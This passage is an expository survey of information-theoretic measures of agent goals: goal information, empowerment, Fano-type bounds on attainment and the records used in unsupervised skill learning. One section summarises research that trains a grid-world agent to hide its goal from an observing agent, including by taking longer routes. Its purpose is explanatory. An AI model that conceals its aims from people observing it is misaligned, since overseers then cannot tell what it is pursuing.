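The independence condition does not hold if, for example, a helper who knows the goal secretly tilts the floor towards the right door. The environment's disturbances then depend on the goal, and the states can reveal it even if the agent stands still. Derpich and colleagues describe this as information leaking past the direct link. Massey's inequality can then fail, so an observer should not use it if anyone else in the environment knows the goal.

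They also prove a data-processing inequality for loops. In a robot, for example, motor commands produce torques, torques change the robot's position, and a camera records the position. If the disturbances at the different points are independent, the directed information from commands to camera images is at most the directed information from torques to positions. Measuring over a longer stretch of the loop cannot raise the figure.

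### Empowerment with and without feedback

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment as a universal measure of how much an agent could influence what it senses. The agent chooses n actions in advance, without looking, and its empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between those actions and the sensor reading that follows. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can bring about. An agent on an infinite grid that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step and 3.70 bits for two.

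Empowerment, like goal information, depends on what the record includes. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to the grid. Without the box, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. With the box, it rises to as much as 7.79 bits nearby if the sensor registers the box's position, but stays at 5.93 bits if the sensor registers only the agent's position.

Open-loop empowerment, which assumes the agent chooses its actions in advance, underestimates what an agent can do in a noisy world. In the lamp example, it is zero, because the lamp ends up on half the time whether the plan is to press or not. An agent that looks first can always get the lamp into the state it wants, so the lamp's final state holds 1 bit of goal information. Open-loop empowerment is therefore not an upper bound on goal information in general, and Massey's inequality requires the closed-loop version, which is 1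 bit here.

Modirshanechi and colleagues use a version in between, which lets actions depend on the history but keeps the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the final state. This can overestimate influence in a noisy world. If rain at step 1 always lasts until step 2, an agent that opens its umbrella in response to the rain scores 1 bit without influencing the weather. The two results they prove with this measure are for deterministic environments, where the agent's actions determine everything it sees.

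In a deterministic environment the simple chain from the beginning of this section works after all, even if the agent reacts to what it sees. The start state and the actions fix the final state, so the goal has nothing to add once the actions are known. Modirshanechi and colleagues apply the data-processing inequality to this chain in their Proposition C.1 and obtain

I(G; S_K) ≤ I(A_0:K−1; S_K) ≤ empowerment.

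They also show that goal information can stay below empowerment whatever the policy. Their environment has a start state and two rooms, and each of the agent's two actions leads to a different room, so empowerment is 1 bit. All three states are equally likely goals, though the agent can't reach the start state in one step. Two of the three goals have to share an action, so the best policy enters one room for two of the goals and the other room for the third, which gives 0.918 bits of goal information.

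The agent could use the remaining capacity by flipping a coin when its goal is out of reach. It would then enter both rooms equally often, and directed information would rise to the full 1 bit. But goal information would fall to 0.667 bits, because the outcome of the flip doesn't depend on the goal. This is why Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising directed information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities".

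### An account of where goal information enters

Massey's inequality concerns the states. For the full trajectory, which also includes the actions, there is an exact formula. Each step adds an action A_t and then a state S_t+1 to the trajectory so far, τ_t. The chain rule splits the goal information accordingly:

I(G; τ_K) = Σ [ I(G; A_t | τ_t) + I(G; S_t+1 | τ_t, A_t) ],

where the sum runs from t = 0 to K − 1. The second term in the brackets is zero at every step, again because the transition probabilities don't depend on the goal. This leaves the accounting identity

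I(G; τ_K) = Σ I(G; A_t | τ_t).

An observer who sees everything therefore learns about the goal only when the agent acts. States still matter, because what an action reveals about the goal can depend on them. In the counterexample with pure noise, "match" reveals the goal only to someone who saw the first state.

Conditioning on the whole history is hard in practice, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If the policy is Markov, meaning that each action depends only on the current state and the goal, a simpler bound is available:

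I(G; τ_K) ≤ Σ I(G; A_t | S_t).

Each term of the accounting identity equals the observer's uncertainty about the next action minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer also knew the goal. When the observer knows the goal and the current state, earlier history doesn't help predict a Markov agent's action, so dropping it leaves the remaining uncertainty unchanged. When the observer doesn't know the goal, earlier history can help, so dropping it can only increase the observer's uncertainty. Each term therefore stays the same or grows.

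The simpler bound can be loose because it counts the same information more than once. In the earlier example of three rooms and 90% reliability, if both doors of each room lead to the same next room, the three choices add 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits, for a total of 0.862 bits. The bound counts 0.531 bits three times, giving 1.593 bits, which is more than the 1 bit there is to learn.

### Training an agent to share or hide its goal

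Strouse and colleagues base their training method on this kind of one-step information. Their agent, Alice, receives its usual reward plus β times the information its behaviour reveals about the goal. A positive β encourages Alice to share the goal with a second agent, Bob, and a negative β encourages Alice to hide it. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob.

Their action information, I(A; G | S), is the average information that an action gives about the goal to someone who knows the current state. To compute it, they compare Alice's policy for the actual goal with a base policy that averages over all goals, weighted by their prior probabilities. The exact formula would weight the goals by their probabilities given the current state, so the result is too high whenever the state already reveals the goal and the actions there differ from the base policy. It is still an upper bound on the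 action information, so multiplying it by the number of steps gives an upper bound on the goal information in the full trajectory.

An upper bound on how much the trajectory reveals about the goal is more useful for training an agent to hide its goal than to share it. If training pushes the bound down to nearly zero, the trajectory must reveal almost nothing about the goal. Pushing the bound up guarantees little, because an agent can raise it by repeating the same signal.

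The first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the top left and top right corners. When the researchers rewarded sharing, Alice mostly moved left or right at once, so the first action revealed the goal and later ones repeated the same information. When they rewarded hiding, Alice went straight up for as long as possible and turned only when it had to. Alice lost no reward by doing this, because both routes were equally short. Training on the information in states instead of actions gave similar policies, as one would expect in a deterministic grid.

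The researchers then trained Bob to reach the same goal while watching Alice. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice hid the goal than when she shared it, and Alice got there first more often, by a similar margin. For each kind of training, they used five Alices and ten Bobs per Alice and reported the best Bob each time, so the comparison reflects a capable observer rather than a typical one.

In a second experiment, Alice needed a key to open the right door. She could take either the key for that door, which revealed her goal, or a master key, which hid it but required a longer route. Alices trained without the extra term, or trained to share, always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied them in nearly every episode. Rewarding Alice for hiding her goal taught her to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob beat or tied those Alices much less than half the time. The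 method can therefore teach an agent to hide its goal even when that requires a longer route, but it did so unreliably in this small game.

### How much an agent needs to know about its own goal

The same quantity can measure a burden on the agent. van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, start from the hypothesis that organisms economise on information because processing it takes energy. They define relevant goal information as the smallest I(G; A_t | S_t) with which an agent can achieve a given level of performance. To find it, they look for the policy that minimises

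I(G; A_t | S_t) − β × expected future reward,

where a larger β puts more weight on reward. In a grid with six rooms, an agent could achieve close to 90% of the best performance with half the goal information that the best performance required.

The agent needed a lot of information about the goal in central areas, where it could lie in any direction, and little near walls and in remote corners, where one direction was nearly always right. The agent needed the most in front of doorways and at the crossing points between them, where it had to commit to one of the rooms.

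Van Dijk and colleagues also asked how much of this information was new, in that the agent hadn't already used it to choose earlier actions. Two cells could require almost the same total information but very different amounts of new information. New information was highest at doorways and corners, and the researchers propose defining sub-goals by such transitions. A bee, for example, first needs to know which patch of flowers it is heading for, and only needs to know which flower once it gets there. In a deterministic world with a known start state, new goal information at step t is the step-t term of the accounting identity.

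An agent that minimises relevant goal information takes actions that suit as many goals as possible and delays its decisions. Van Dijk and colleagues relate this to empowerment, since an agent that maximises empowerment also keeps its options open. They add that such an agent hides its goal from observers, because an action that requires little goal information also reveals little. Strouse's Alice does this when she goes straight up the grid before turning. An agent that only wants to save effort can therefore look secretive.

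### Recorded actions and empowerment

Massey's inequality does not extend from the state sequence to the full trajectory. Suppose an agent could only press the buttons from the earlier example, which are wired to nothing. Its full trajectory could still identify its goal completely, but its empowerment would be zero. Klyubin and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent has no control over the world if a hundred different actions all lead to the same result.

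The state sequence would contain no goal information, as Massey's inequality requires. Researchers who want evidence that an agent's goal affects the world should therefore calculate goal information from the states alone. They still need the actions to calculate the directed information.

The same problem can arise within the states if a state description includes parts of the agent. If pressing a dead button leaves the agent's arm in a different position, and the observer counts the arm's position as part of the state, then the agent influences the state. Empowerment and goal information will both be positive, although nothing outside the agent has changed. Both measures therefore depend on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment.

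### How goal information changes over time

Extending a recording never reduces the information it contains about the goal, because the longer recording includes the shorter one. Since the total can't exceed the goal's entropy, H(G), most steps of a long episode can add only very little.

The goal information in the current state, I(G; S_t), need not fade while the agent keeps consulting its goal, as in the example with eight goals. It can also disappear and return. Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals, and enters the left room for one and the right room for the other. It then returns to the hall and enters the same room again. I(G; S_t) is 1 bit in the room, 0 bits in the hall, and 1 bit when the agent is back in the room.

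If the agent stops using its goal at step m and from then on chooses its actions from the current state alone, then G → S_m → S_{m+1} → … is a Markov chain. By the data-processing inequality, I(G; S_t) cannot increase after step m.

For example, let two agents start in a hall and head for the left or right room, depending on their goal. Whatever an agent tries to do, the floor takes it to the wrong room 10% of the time. One agent heads for its goal room at every step. The other stops using its goal after step 1 and tries to stay wherever it is. The goal information, in bits, develops as follows:

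| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps using its goal: current state | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Keeps using its goal: all states so far | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.862 | 0.922 |
| Stops after step 1: current state | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.198 | 0.125 |
| Stops after step 1: all states so far | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The agent that keeps using its goal corrects the errors the floor introduces, so its current state remains as informative about the goal as at the start, and its state sequence becomes more informative. The other agent's current position gradually becomes useless to an observer, while its state sequence keeps the information from step 1 but gains no more.

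A rise in I(G; S_t) therefore shows that something after step t − 1 still depended on the goal. If the agent has a memory that the observer leaves out of the state, this could be that memory rather than the goal itself. For example, an agent could note down which room it first entered, forget its goal, return to the hall and later go back to the room in its notes. The goal information in its location would fall to zero and then rise again. Counting the notes as part of the state restores the Markov chain, and the information does not rise again.

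## How closely is goal information tied to reaching goals?

An agent can reveal its goal without reaching it, so goal information and goal attainment are different quantities. They still limit each other, and how tightly they do so depends on what counts as reaching a goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues identify three common criteria and match each to a record of behaviour.

### Three criteria for success

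A persistent goal stays in place indefinitely. The agent earns a reward of 1 − γ for every step it spends at the goal, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. The expected sum of these discounted rewards equals the probability that the discounted future state, S_γ,+, is the goal.

Under exact timing, the agent succeeds only if it is at the goal at step K. Its score is the probability that the final state, S_K, is the goal.

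With an opportunity window, the agent has to reach the goal by step K. First reaching it at step t earns γ^(t−1), and later steps don't change that amount.

Modirshanechi and colleagues use a river crossing to show that these criteria can favour different behaviour. An agent wants to get to the other bank. It can jump at once, with an 8% chance of success, or walk one step and jump from there, with a 10% chance. It can also take the bridge, which is certain to work but takes three steps. A failed jump ends the attempt. Let K be 2 and γ be 0.5, and suppose the agent stays on the far bank once it gets there. The plans then score as follows:

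| Plan | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.05 |
| Take the bridge | **0.25** | 0 | 0 |

The bridge is best for a persistent goal because, after a short delay, the agent can earn reward on the far bank forever. It is useless under the other two criteria because the agent arrives one step too late. Exact timing favours the better jump because arriving early earns nothing extra. The opportunity window favours the immediate jump because waiting a step halves the reward. With these jumps, each criterion favours a different plan for any γ between about 0.28 and 0.8. At γ = 0.9, waiting reduces the reward less, so the opportunity window also favours the better jump.

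There are several cases in which the criteria agree:

- If only the first step counts, all three are the same.
- If the agent doesn't know K and draws it from the geometric distribution that defines S_γ,+, exact timing becomes the persistent-goal criterion.
- In a deterministic environment, taking the shortest path is optimal both for a persistent goal and for a window of any length, as long as γ is strictly between 0 and 1.
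- With an endless window, the same stationary policies are optimal as for a persistent goal, even in a noisy environment.
- If the agent can wait in any state and γ is 1, some policy is optimal for both the window and exact timing, because an agent that arrives early can stay where it is until step K.

Outside such cases, a learning algorithm built for one criterion may do badly on another. Hindsight Experience Replay, for example, learns from failed attempts by treating the state the agent reached as the goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that its simplest version uses the final state, which suits a criterion that requires reaching the goal at an exact time.

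### Goal sensitivity

An agent may reach a goal often simply because the environment takes it there. To allow for this, Modirshanechi and colleagues compare how well the agent does on a goal when it pursues that goal and when it pursues another. Let J(g | g′) be its score on goal g while it pursues goal g′. With N equally likely goals, its average attainment is

J = (1/N) Σ J(g | g),

and its goal sensitivity is

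C = (1/N²) Σ [J(g | g) − J(g | g′)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of goals. If an agent has two rooms as its possible goals and enters the right one 90% of the time, its attainment is 0.9 and its goal sensitivity is 0.4.

A policy is consistent if J(g | g) ≥ J(g | g′) for every pair of goals, meaning the agent never does better on a goal by pursuing a different one. Goal sensitivity is then at least zero. Consistency is easy to achieve when the agent has a fixed set of behaviours. For each goal, the agent picks the behaviour that scores highest on that goal from its start state, so no behaviour it picks for another goal can score higher.

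Theorem 5.1 of Modirshanechi and colleagues connects goal sensitivity to attainment. Separating the two terms in the definition gives

C = J − (1/N²) Σ J(g | g′).

Under exact timing, J(g | g′) is the probability of being in state g at step K while pursuing g′. Every state is a possible goal and the agent must be in exactly one state, so for each g′ these probabilities add up to 1 over all g. The double sum is therefore N, and

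J = C + 1/N.

The same argument works for a persistent goal if the discounted future state replaces the final state. The term 1/N is the attainment of an agent that ignores its goal. Since this term is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest goal sensitivity also has the highest attainment.

In deterministic environments, goal sensitivity is also related to empowerment. If an agent can reach M different states in exactly K steps, its best possible attainment under exact timing is M/N, so its maximum goal sensitivity, C\*, is (M − 1)/N. Its empowerment is log₂ M, which equals log₂(1 + N C\*). In the earlier environment with a start state and two rooms, C\* is 1/3 and empowerment is 1 bit.

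The opportunity window breaks the equality because an agent can visit several goals in one episode, so its scores need not add up to 1. They can't be negative, however. Dropping all the terms in which g and g′ differ can only make the double sum smaller, and what remains is NJ. Therefore C ≤ J − J/N, or

J ≥ C × N/(N − 1).

Equality holds when the agent never visits a goal that it isn't pursuing.

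High goal sensitivity still guarantees high attainment, but the most sensitive policy may not be the best one. The following example has the same structure as the counterexample of Modirshanechi and colleagues. An agent in a hall has two steps, no discounting and four possible goals: the hall, a cupboard, room A and room B. It can reach the first three directly and with certainty. It can reach B by going through A, which always works, or by a direct route, which works 90% of the time and otherwise locks the agent in the cupboard.

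| Route to B | Attainment | Goal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Through A | 1.000 | 0.688 |
| Direct | 0.975 | 0.725 |

Going through A is more reliable, but the agent then also visits A when it wants B, which makes it less sensitive to whether A is the goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the most sensitive policy falls short of the best attainment by at most 1 − C\* × N/(N − 1). Here that limit is 0.033, and the actual shortfall is 0.025.

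### The lower bound from Fano's inequality

An observer who sees the state an agent ended up in can guess that this state was its goal. Under exact timing, the guess is correct if and only if the agent succeeds, so the guess is correct with probability J. The same is true for a persistent goal if the observer sees the discounted future state. Modirshanechi and colleagues use this in Theorem 6.1 to derive bounds on goal information from attainment.

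The lower bound comes from an inequality that Robert Fano established in 1952. *Quantum information theory* gives a short proof, which applies here as follows. Let X be the reached state, and let E record whether the guess was wrong. Anyone who knows both G and X also knows E, so

H(G | X) = H(G, E | X) = H(E | X) + H(G | E, X).

The first term on the right is at most the entropy of E, which is

h(J) = J log₂(1/J) + (1 − J) log₂(1/(1 − J)).

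The second term is zero when the guess is right. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − J, at most N − 1 goals remain, and the uncertainty is at most log₂(N − 1). Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty of log₂ N gives

I(G; X) ≥ log₂ N − h(J) − (1 − J) log₂(N − 1).

This bound doesn't require consistency, because Fano's inequality holds for any guess, good or bad. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) notes that the guess may even be "randomly generated by any means".

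The bound is zero when attainment is at chance (J = 1/N) and rises as attainment moves away from chance in either direction. With four goals, an agent that never reaches its goal still reveals at least 0.415 bits about it, because an observer who knows that the agent always fails can rule out its final state as the goal.

### The upper bound and the need for consistency

The upper bound depends on how little uncertainty the observer can have left after seeing X. Suppose she then gives the most likely goal a probability of 1/2. Her uncertainty is smallest, at 1 bit, if one other goal has the remaining 1/2. In general, if the most likely goal has probability 1/k for a whole number k, she has at least log₂ k bits of uncertainty left.

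Success rates between these points can come from a mixture of observations. For example, a success rate of 75% could mean that the observer is certain half the time and torn between two goals the other half. Her average uncertainty is then 0.5 bits. If every observation instead left her 75% sure of one goal and 25% sure of another, it would be 0.811 bits. The minimum average uncertainty therefore lies on straight lines between the points for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Rioul (2023), in *The Interplay between Error, Total Variation, Alpha-Entropy and Guessing*, proves this reverse Fano inequality for a wide class of uncertainty measures and credits the version for entropy to Kovalevsky in 1965. For a success rate of at least 1/2, it gives H(G | X) ≥ 2(1 − J), and hence

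I(G; X) ≤ log₂ N − 2(1 − J).

For lower success rates, the bound follows the next line segments down to zero at J = 1/N.

The reverse inequality applies only to the best possible guess. When all goals are equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that the best guess after seeing state x is the goal g with the largest J(x | g). Consistency ensures that this goal is x itself, so the observer can't do better than guessing the reached state.

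An inconsistent agent can exceed the upper bound. Suppose an agent has four goals and always reaches A and B, but goes to D when its goal is C and to C when its goal is D. Its attainment is 50%, but an observer who knows about the swap can always identify the goal. Goal information is therefore 2 bits, above the 1-bit upper bound for a consistent agent with the same attainment.

For a consistent agent with four equally likely goals, the bounds are:

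| Attainment | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 1.90 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gap exists because agents with the same attainment can fail in different ways. An agent with 90% attainment provides 1.37 bits if it is equally reliable for every goal and its failures are spread evenly over the three wrong rooms. It provides more if its failures are concentrated. For example, an agent that always reaches three of its goals, but goes to one particular wrong room 40% of the time when given the fourth, also has 90% attainment but provides 1.70 bits. This is the most that any agent with 90% attainment can provide when the record has only four possible values, so the upper bound of 1.80 is slightly loose here. At 50% attainment, an agent reaches the upper bound if it goes to room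 A for goals A and C, and to room B for goals B and D.

One consistent agent can therefore have higher attainment than another but less goal information. The agent that uses only two rooms has 50% attainment and 1 bit of goal information. An agent with 75% attainment and evenly spread failures has 0.79 bits. If researchers measure 1 bit and know that the agent is consistent, they can conclude that its attainment is between 50% and about 81%.

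### The opportunity window and the first-visit vector

The argument from guessing doesn't work for an opportunity window. An agent may pass through several possible goals before the window closes, so no single reached state indicates success. The first-visit vector, F^K,γ, solves this by recording what the agent would have earned for every possible goal. When the agent pursues g′, the average of the entry for g is J(g | g′).

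Let P_g be the distribution of the whole vector when the agent pursues g, and let P be the average of these distributions over all goals. Goal sensitivity can then be written as

C = (1/N) Σ [average of F_g under P_g − average of F_g under P].

Each entry lies between 0 and 1, so each difference is at most the total variation distance between P_g and P. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits it in turn:

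(total variation distance)² ≤ ½ D(P_g ‖ P).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P_g of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. This form of the inequality uses the natural logarithm, so information is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The average of D(P_g ‖ P) over all goals is the mutual information between the goal and the vector. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, this gives

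C² ≤ ½ I(G; F^K,γ), or I(G; F^K,γ) ≥ 2C² nats.

The bound doesn't require consistency, but it can be weak. Goal sensitivity is always below 1, so the bound never guarantees more than 2 nats (about 2.89 bits). If an agent has 1,024 goals, always reaches the right one and never visits another, the vector holds 10 bits of goal information, but the bound guarantees only 2.88.

A bound in the other direction requires more than consistency. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent always reaches g at step 2 when g is its goal. When it has any other goal, it reaches g at step 1 half the time and otherwise never reaches it. Its average score on g is 0.5 in both cases, so g adds nothing to its sensitivity, but when it arrives still reveals whether g is its goal.

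Modirshanechi and colleagues rule out such cases with a stronger condition, stochastic consistency. For every threshold, pursuing g must make a score on g at or above that threshold at least as likely as it is on average over all goals. They add two further assumptions:

- Every value that an entry can take must have probability at least η under the average distribution P.
- Once the observer knows the entry for the goal in question, the other entries may contribute at most ε nats on average.

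With γ strictly between 0 and 1 and K greater than 1, the result is

I(G; F^K,γ) ≤ 4C/(ηδ²) + ε nats,

where δ is the smaller of γ^(K−1) and γ^(K−2)(1 − γ). This is rarely informative. With K = 2 and γ = 0.5, as at the river, the most favourable η is 1/2, and the bound becomes 32C + ε. With four goals, goal information can't exceed 1.39 nats anyway, so the bound helps only if goal sensitivity is below about 0.04. Modirshanechi and colleagues regard the best choice of record for the opportunity window as an open question.

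The three criteria and their records match up as follows:

| Criterion | Matching record | Lower bound on goal information | Upper bound on goal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | Discounted future state, S_γ,+ | Fano | Reverse Fano, if the policy is consistent |
| Exact timing | Final state, S_K | Fano | Reverse Fano, if the policy is consistent |
| Opportunity window | First-visit vector, F^K,γ | 2C² nats | Only with the three extra assumptions |

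The lower bounds for the final state and the first-visit vector also hold for the state sequence and the full trajectory, by the ordering of records. The upper bounds don't carry over, because a richer record may reveal the goal in ways unrelated to reaching it.

### A floor for goals that are not states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Fano's inequality for a wider class of goals. They define a goal as the set of state sequences that satisfy it, such as all those in which someone eats an apple after finishing a coffee. The goals must be equally likely and disjoint, so no sequence satisfies two of them. No goal may be satisfied before the agent acts. A sequence need not satisfy any goal.

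An observer guesses whichever goal the sequence satisfies, or a fixed default if it satisfies none. The guess is right at least as often as the agent succeeds. Applying Fano's inequality as before gives a floor, B(s), on the goal information in the state sequence from start state s:

B(s) = log₂ N − h(J) − (1 − J) log₂(N − 1) if J ≥ 1/N, and 0 otherwise.

This is the lower bound from Theorem 6.1, except that it is zero below chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues need this exception because their J only limits how often the guess is wrong. An agent that satisfies no goal may produce the same sequence every time and reveal nothing about its goal. Under exact timing, however, every state is a goal, so an agent that misses its goal must end up at a different one.

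Their J can also be lower than the actual success rate. It comes from individual power, a measure by Heitzig and Potham of how well someone could attain each of a family of goals. This measure discounts each success by γ for every step it takes, then raises each goal's score to a power ζ before combining the scores. A larger ζ favours a few reliable options over many uncertain ones. Both adjustments can only lower J, so the floor remains valid but becomes looser:

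| Four goals, each with the same result | J | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success, no discount, ζ = 1 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| 90% success, no discount, ζ = 2 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Certain success at step 5, γ = 0.9, ζ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the sequence identifies the goal with certainty and holds 2 bits of goal information, but the floor guarantees less than a fifth of that.

Requiring goals to be disjoint excludes many ordinary cases, since an agent can pass through several places on one walk. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the first target the agent enters. Entering another target first then counts as a failure, which lowers the floor further. They also derive a separate floor for overlapping goals.

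The reverse Fano bound of Modirshanechi and colleagues does not extend to this setting, even for consistent policies. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an agent has one of two possible goals and reaches it 90% of the time. Otherwise it ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. The observer learns the goal in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so goal information is 0.9 bits. This is above the floor of 0.531 bits, but it also exceeds the maximum of 0.8 bits that the reverse Fano formula would give with J = 0.9. The formula fails because the observer can still guess the goal after a failure and be right half the time, which raises her success rate to 95%. Theorem 6.1 avoids this problem by treating every state, including a failure state, as a possible goal.

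In the 50,000 random one-step situations described earlier, the floor averaged 0.274 bits, or about 55% of the average goal information. These situations made up 1,000 environments of 50 states each. The start state with the highest floor also had the most goal information in 42% of environments, and on average it ranked at the 96th percentile for goal information. Choosing states for high attainment therefore usually gives high goal information, but often not the maximum.

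### When some goals are more likely than others

The goal prior doesn't affect how well an agent does on any particular goal, so the disagreement at the river remains. It does affect averages over goals. If the goals have different probabilities, goal sensitivity compares two goals drawn independently from the prior, and the exact relation for a persistent goal or exact timing becomes

p_min + C ≤ J ≤ p_max + C,

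where p_min and p_max are the smallest and largest goal probabilities. An agent that ignores its goal no longer has a fixed attainment of 1/N, since it does better by always going to the likeliest goal.

As a result, the most sensitive policy may no longer have the highest attainment. Suppose A is the goal 80% of the time, and B and C are the goal 10% of the time each. When the goal is B, the agent can take a route that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise leads to A, or one that succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise leads to C. The first route has higher attainment, but the second gives higher goal sensitivity because it never leads to A. The loss in attainment from choosing the most sensitive policy is at most p_max − p_min.

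For the lower bound on goal information, the entropy of the prior, H(G), replaces log₂ N:

I(G; X) ≥ H(G) − h(J) − (1 − J) log₂(N − 1).

The last term can make this bound very weak if there are many goals that the agent almost never has. *An information diffusion Fano inequality* (2015) gives a more general form that doesn't assume a uniform prior. In its simplest version, it depends only on the largest goal probability:

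I(G; X) ≥ J log₂(1/p_max) − h(J).

Suppose ten common goals share 99% of the probability equally, and a million rare goals share the remaining 1%. If attainment is 90%, the bound based on H(G) guarantees 1.11 bits, while the bound based on p_max guarantees 2.53 bits.

The upper bound needs a stronger kind of consistency, because a sensible observer now takes the prior into account. Suppose A is nine times as likely to be the goal as B. The agent always reaches B when it wants B, but also ends up there 20% of the time when it wants A. This policy can be consistent in the original sense. An observer who finds the agent at B should nevertheless guess A, which is the goal in 64% of such cases. To make the reached state the best guess, Modirshanechi and colleagues require

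J(g | g) ≥ J(g | g′) × max{1, p(g′)/p(g)}

for every pair of goals. Choosing the best available behaviour for each goal no longer guarantees this. In the example, the agent would have to end up at B in at most one in nine of the episodes in which it wants A, and a noisy environment may make that impossible.

The bound of 2C² nats for the opportunity window holds for any prior, as long as goal sensitivity is computed with the same prior. The proof uses only the average distribution P, and a non-uniform prior changes the weights in that average.

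## What happens when the observed variable does not match the task?

Engineers often train a robot before they know which goals it will have to reach. In unsupervised skill learning, an agent learns a set of behaviours without external reward. Each behaviour has a label, Z, called a skill, and the agent earns reward when an observer can tell from a record of its behaviour, X, which skill it is using. Once the goals are known, a mapping f assigns a skill f(g) to each goal g. The designer has to choose what to record before knowing the task, so X may not match the task.

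Most of these methods maximise the skill information, I(Z; X), with all skills equally likely. The exact value depends on the posterior p(z | x), which is hard to compute, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to guess the skill. If q(z | x) is the probability it gives to skill z, then

I(Z; X) ≥ H(Z) + average of log₂ q(Z | X).

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the discriminator's estimate, q(z | x), which can't be negative. With four skills and a discriminator that always assigns 90% probability to the correct one, the lower bound is 1.85 bits out of a possible 2. The agent is rewarded with log q(z | x), so it learns behaviour from which the discriminator can identify the skill.

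### The records that the main methods use

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) used the final state, given the start state, as the observed variable. They argued that behaviours that end in the same state are not really different. If one of three skills leads to state A and the other two lead to state B, the agent has only two real choices. The final state then gives 0.918 bits of information about the skill if all three are drawn equally often, and 1 bit if the first is drawn half the time. In their grid-world experiment, each behaviour had a 5% chance of stopping at each step, so the final state was in effect the discounted future state with γ = 0.95.

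The discriminator in DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") predicts the skill from a single state, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Summed over an episode, the exact objective is the number of steps times the information that a state from a uniformly random step carries about the skill. If later steps are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the random state becomes the discounted future state. DIAYN can therefore miss differences in the order of states, such as those between two agents that alternate between the same two rooms but start in different ones.

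*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced VALOR, which was designed to find behaviours such as moving in a circle as well as going to a particular place. Its discriminator receives a summary of the state sequence, made up of the changes between 11 equally spaced observations. It doesn't receive the actions, because the agent could otherwise signal its skill through them and ignore the environment.

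In DADS (Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills), the observed variable is the next state, given the current one. According to *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), DADS compares the probability of that next state under the actual skill with its average probability under randomly drawn skills.

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of successive states. It writes each pair as τ but warns that τ doesn't stand for a trajectory of states and actions. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) also uses pairs, with the first state drawn from the discounted occupancy, the distribution of the discounted future state.

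Modirshanechi and colleagues sort some of these methods differently. They cite VALOR and CIC as examples of methods that use the full trajectory, although neither discriminator sees the actions and CIC's sees only two states at a time. They cite DADS as an example of a method that uses the final state, but its objective is closer to the state sequence. If the policy is Markov,

I(Z; S_1:K) ≤ Σ I(Z; S_t+1 | S_t),

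with the sum running from t = 0 to K − 1. The argument is the same as for the earlier bound on actions. DADS maximises terms like those on the right, so it can reward skills that all end in the same place.

### Different paths to the same place

Modirshanechi and colleagues use such a set of skills to show what a mismatch can do. Suppose a building has a hall, four corridors and a courtyard. An agent starts in the hall and has four skills. Each one takes it through a different corridor at step 1 and into the courtyard at step 2. The skill information then depends on the record:

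| Record | Method with a similar record | Skill information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| State sequence | VALOR | 2 |
| Two successive states at a random step | CIC | 2 |
| One state at a random step | DIAYN | 1 |
| Final state | Variational Intrinsic Control | 0 |

The skills achieve the maximum for the state sequence, so training on that sequence gives no incentive to change them. Suppose the task is to be at the goal at exactly step 2, and all six places are equally likely goals. Every skill leaves the agent in the courtyard at that step, so however the mapping assigns skills to goals, attainment is 1/6, which is chance, and goal sensitivity is zero.

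The same skills are useful if the agent only has to reach the goal by step 2. It can then reach any corridor by choosing the right skill, and every skill takes it to the courtyard. Without discounting, attainment is 5/6 and goal sensitivity is 1/2.

Training on the final state avoids this failure. If the final state identifies the skill, so does the state sequence, by the data-processing inequality. If each of M skills always leads to a different final state, a sensible mapping gives an attainment of M/N under exact timing. Training on the state sequence may also produce different final states, but its objective doesn't favour them.

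### When the goals use some skills more than others

Even with the right record, the amount of information about the skill can differ from the amount about the goal. All skills are treated as equally likely in training, but the agent may need some far more often than others to pursue its goals. Suppose an agent has 64 skills that take different paths to two rooms, and the mapping from goals to skills includes only the fastest path to each room. During training, the state sequence holds 6 bits of information about the skill. When pursuing goals, the agent uses only two skills, so no record can hold more than 1 bit of information about the goal.

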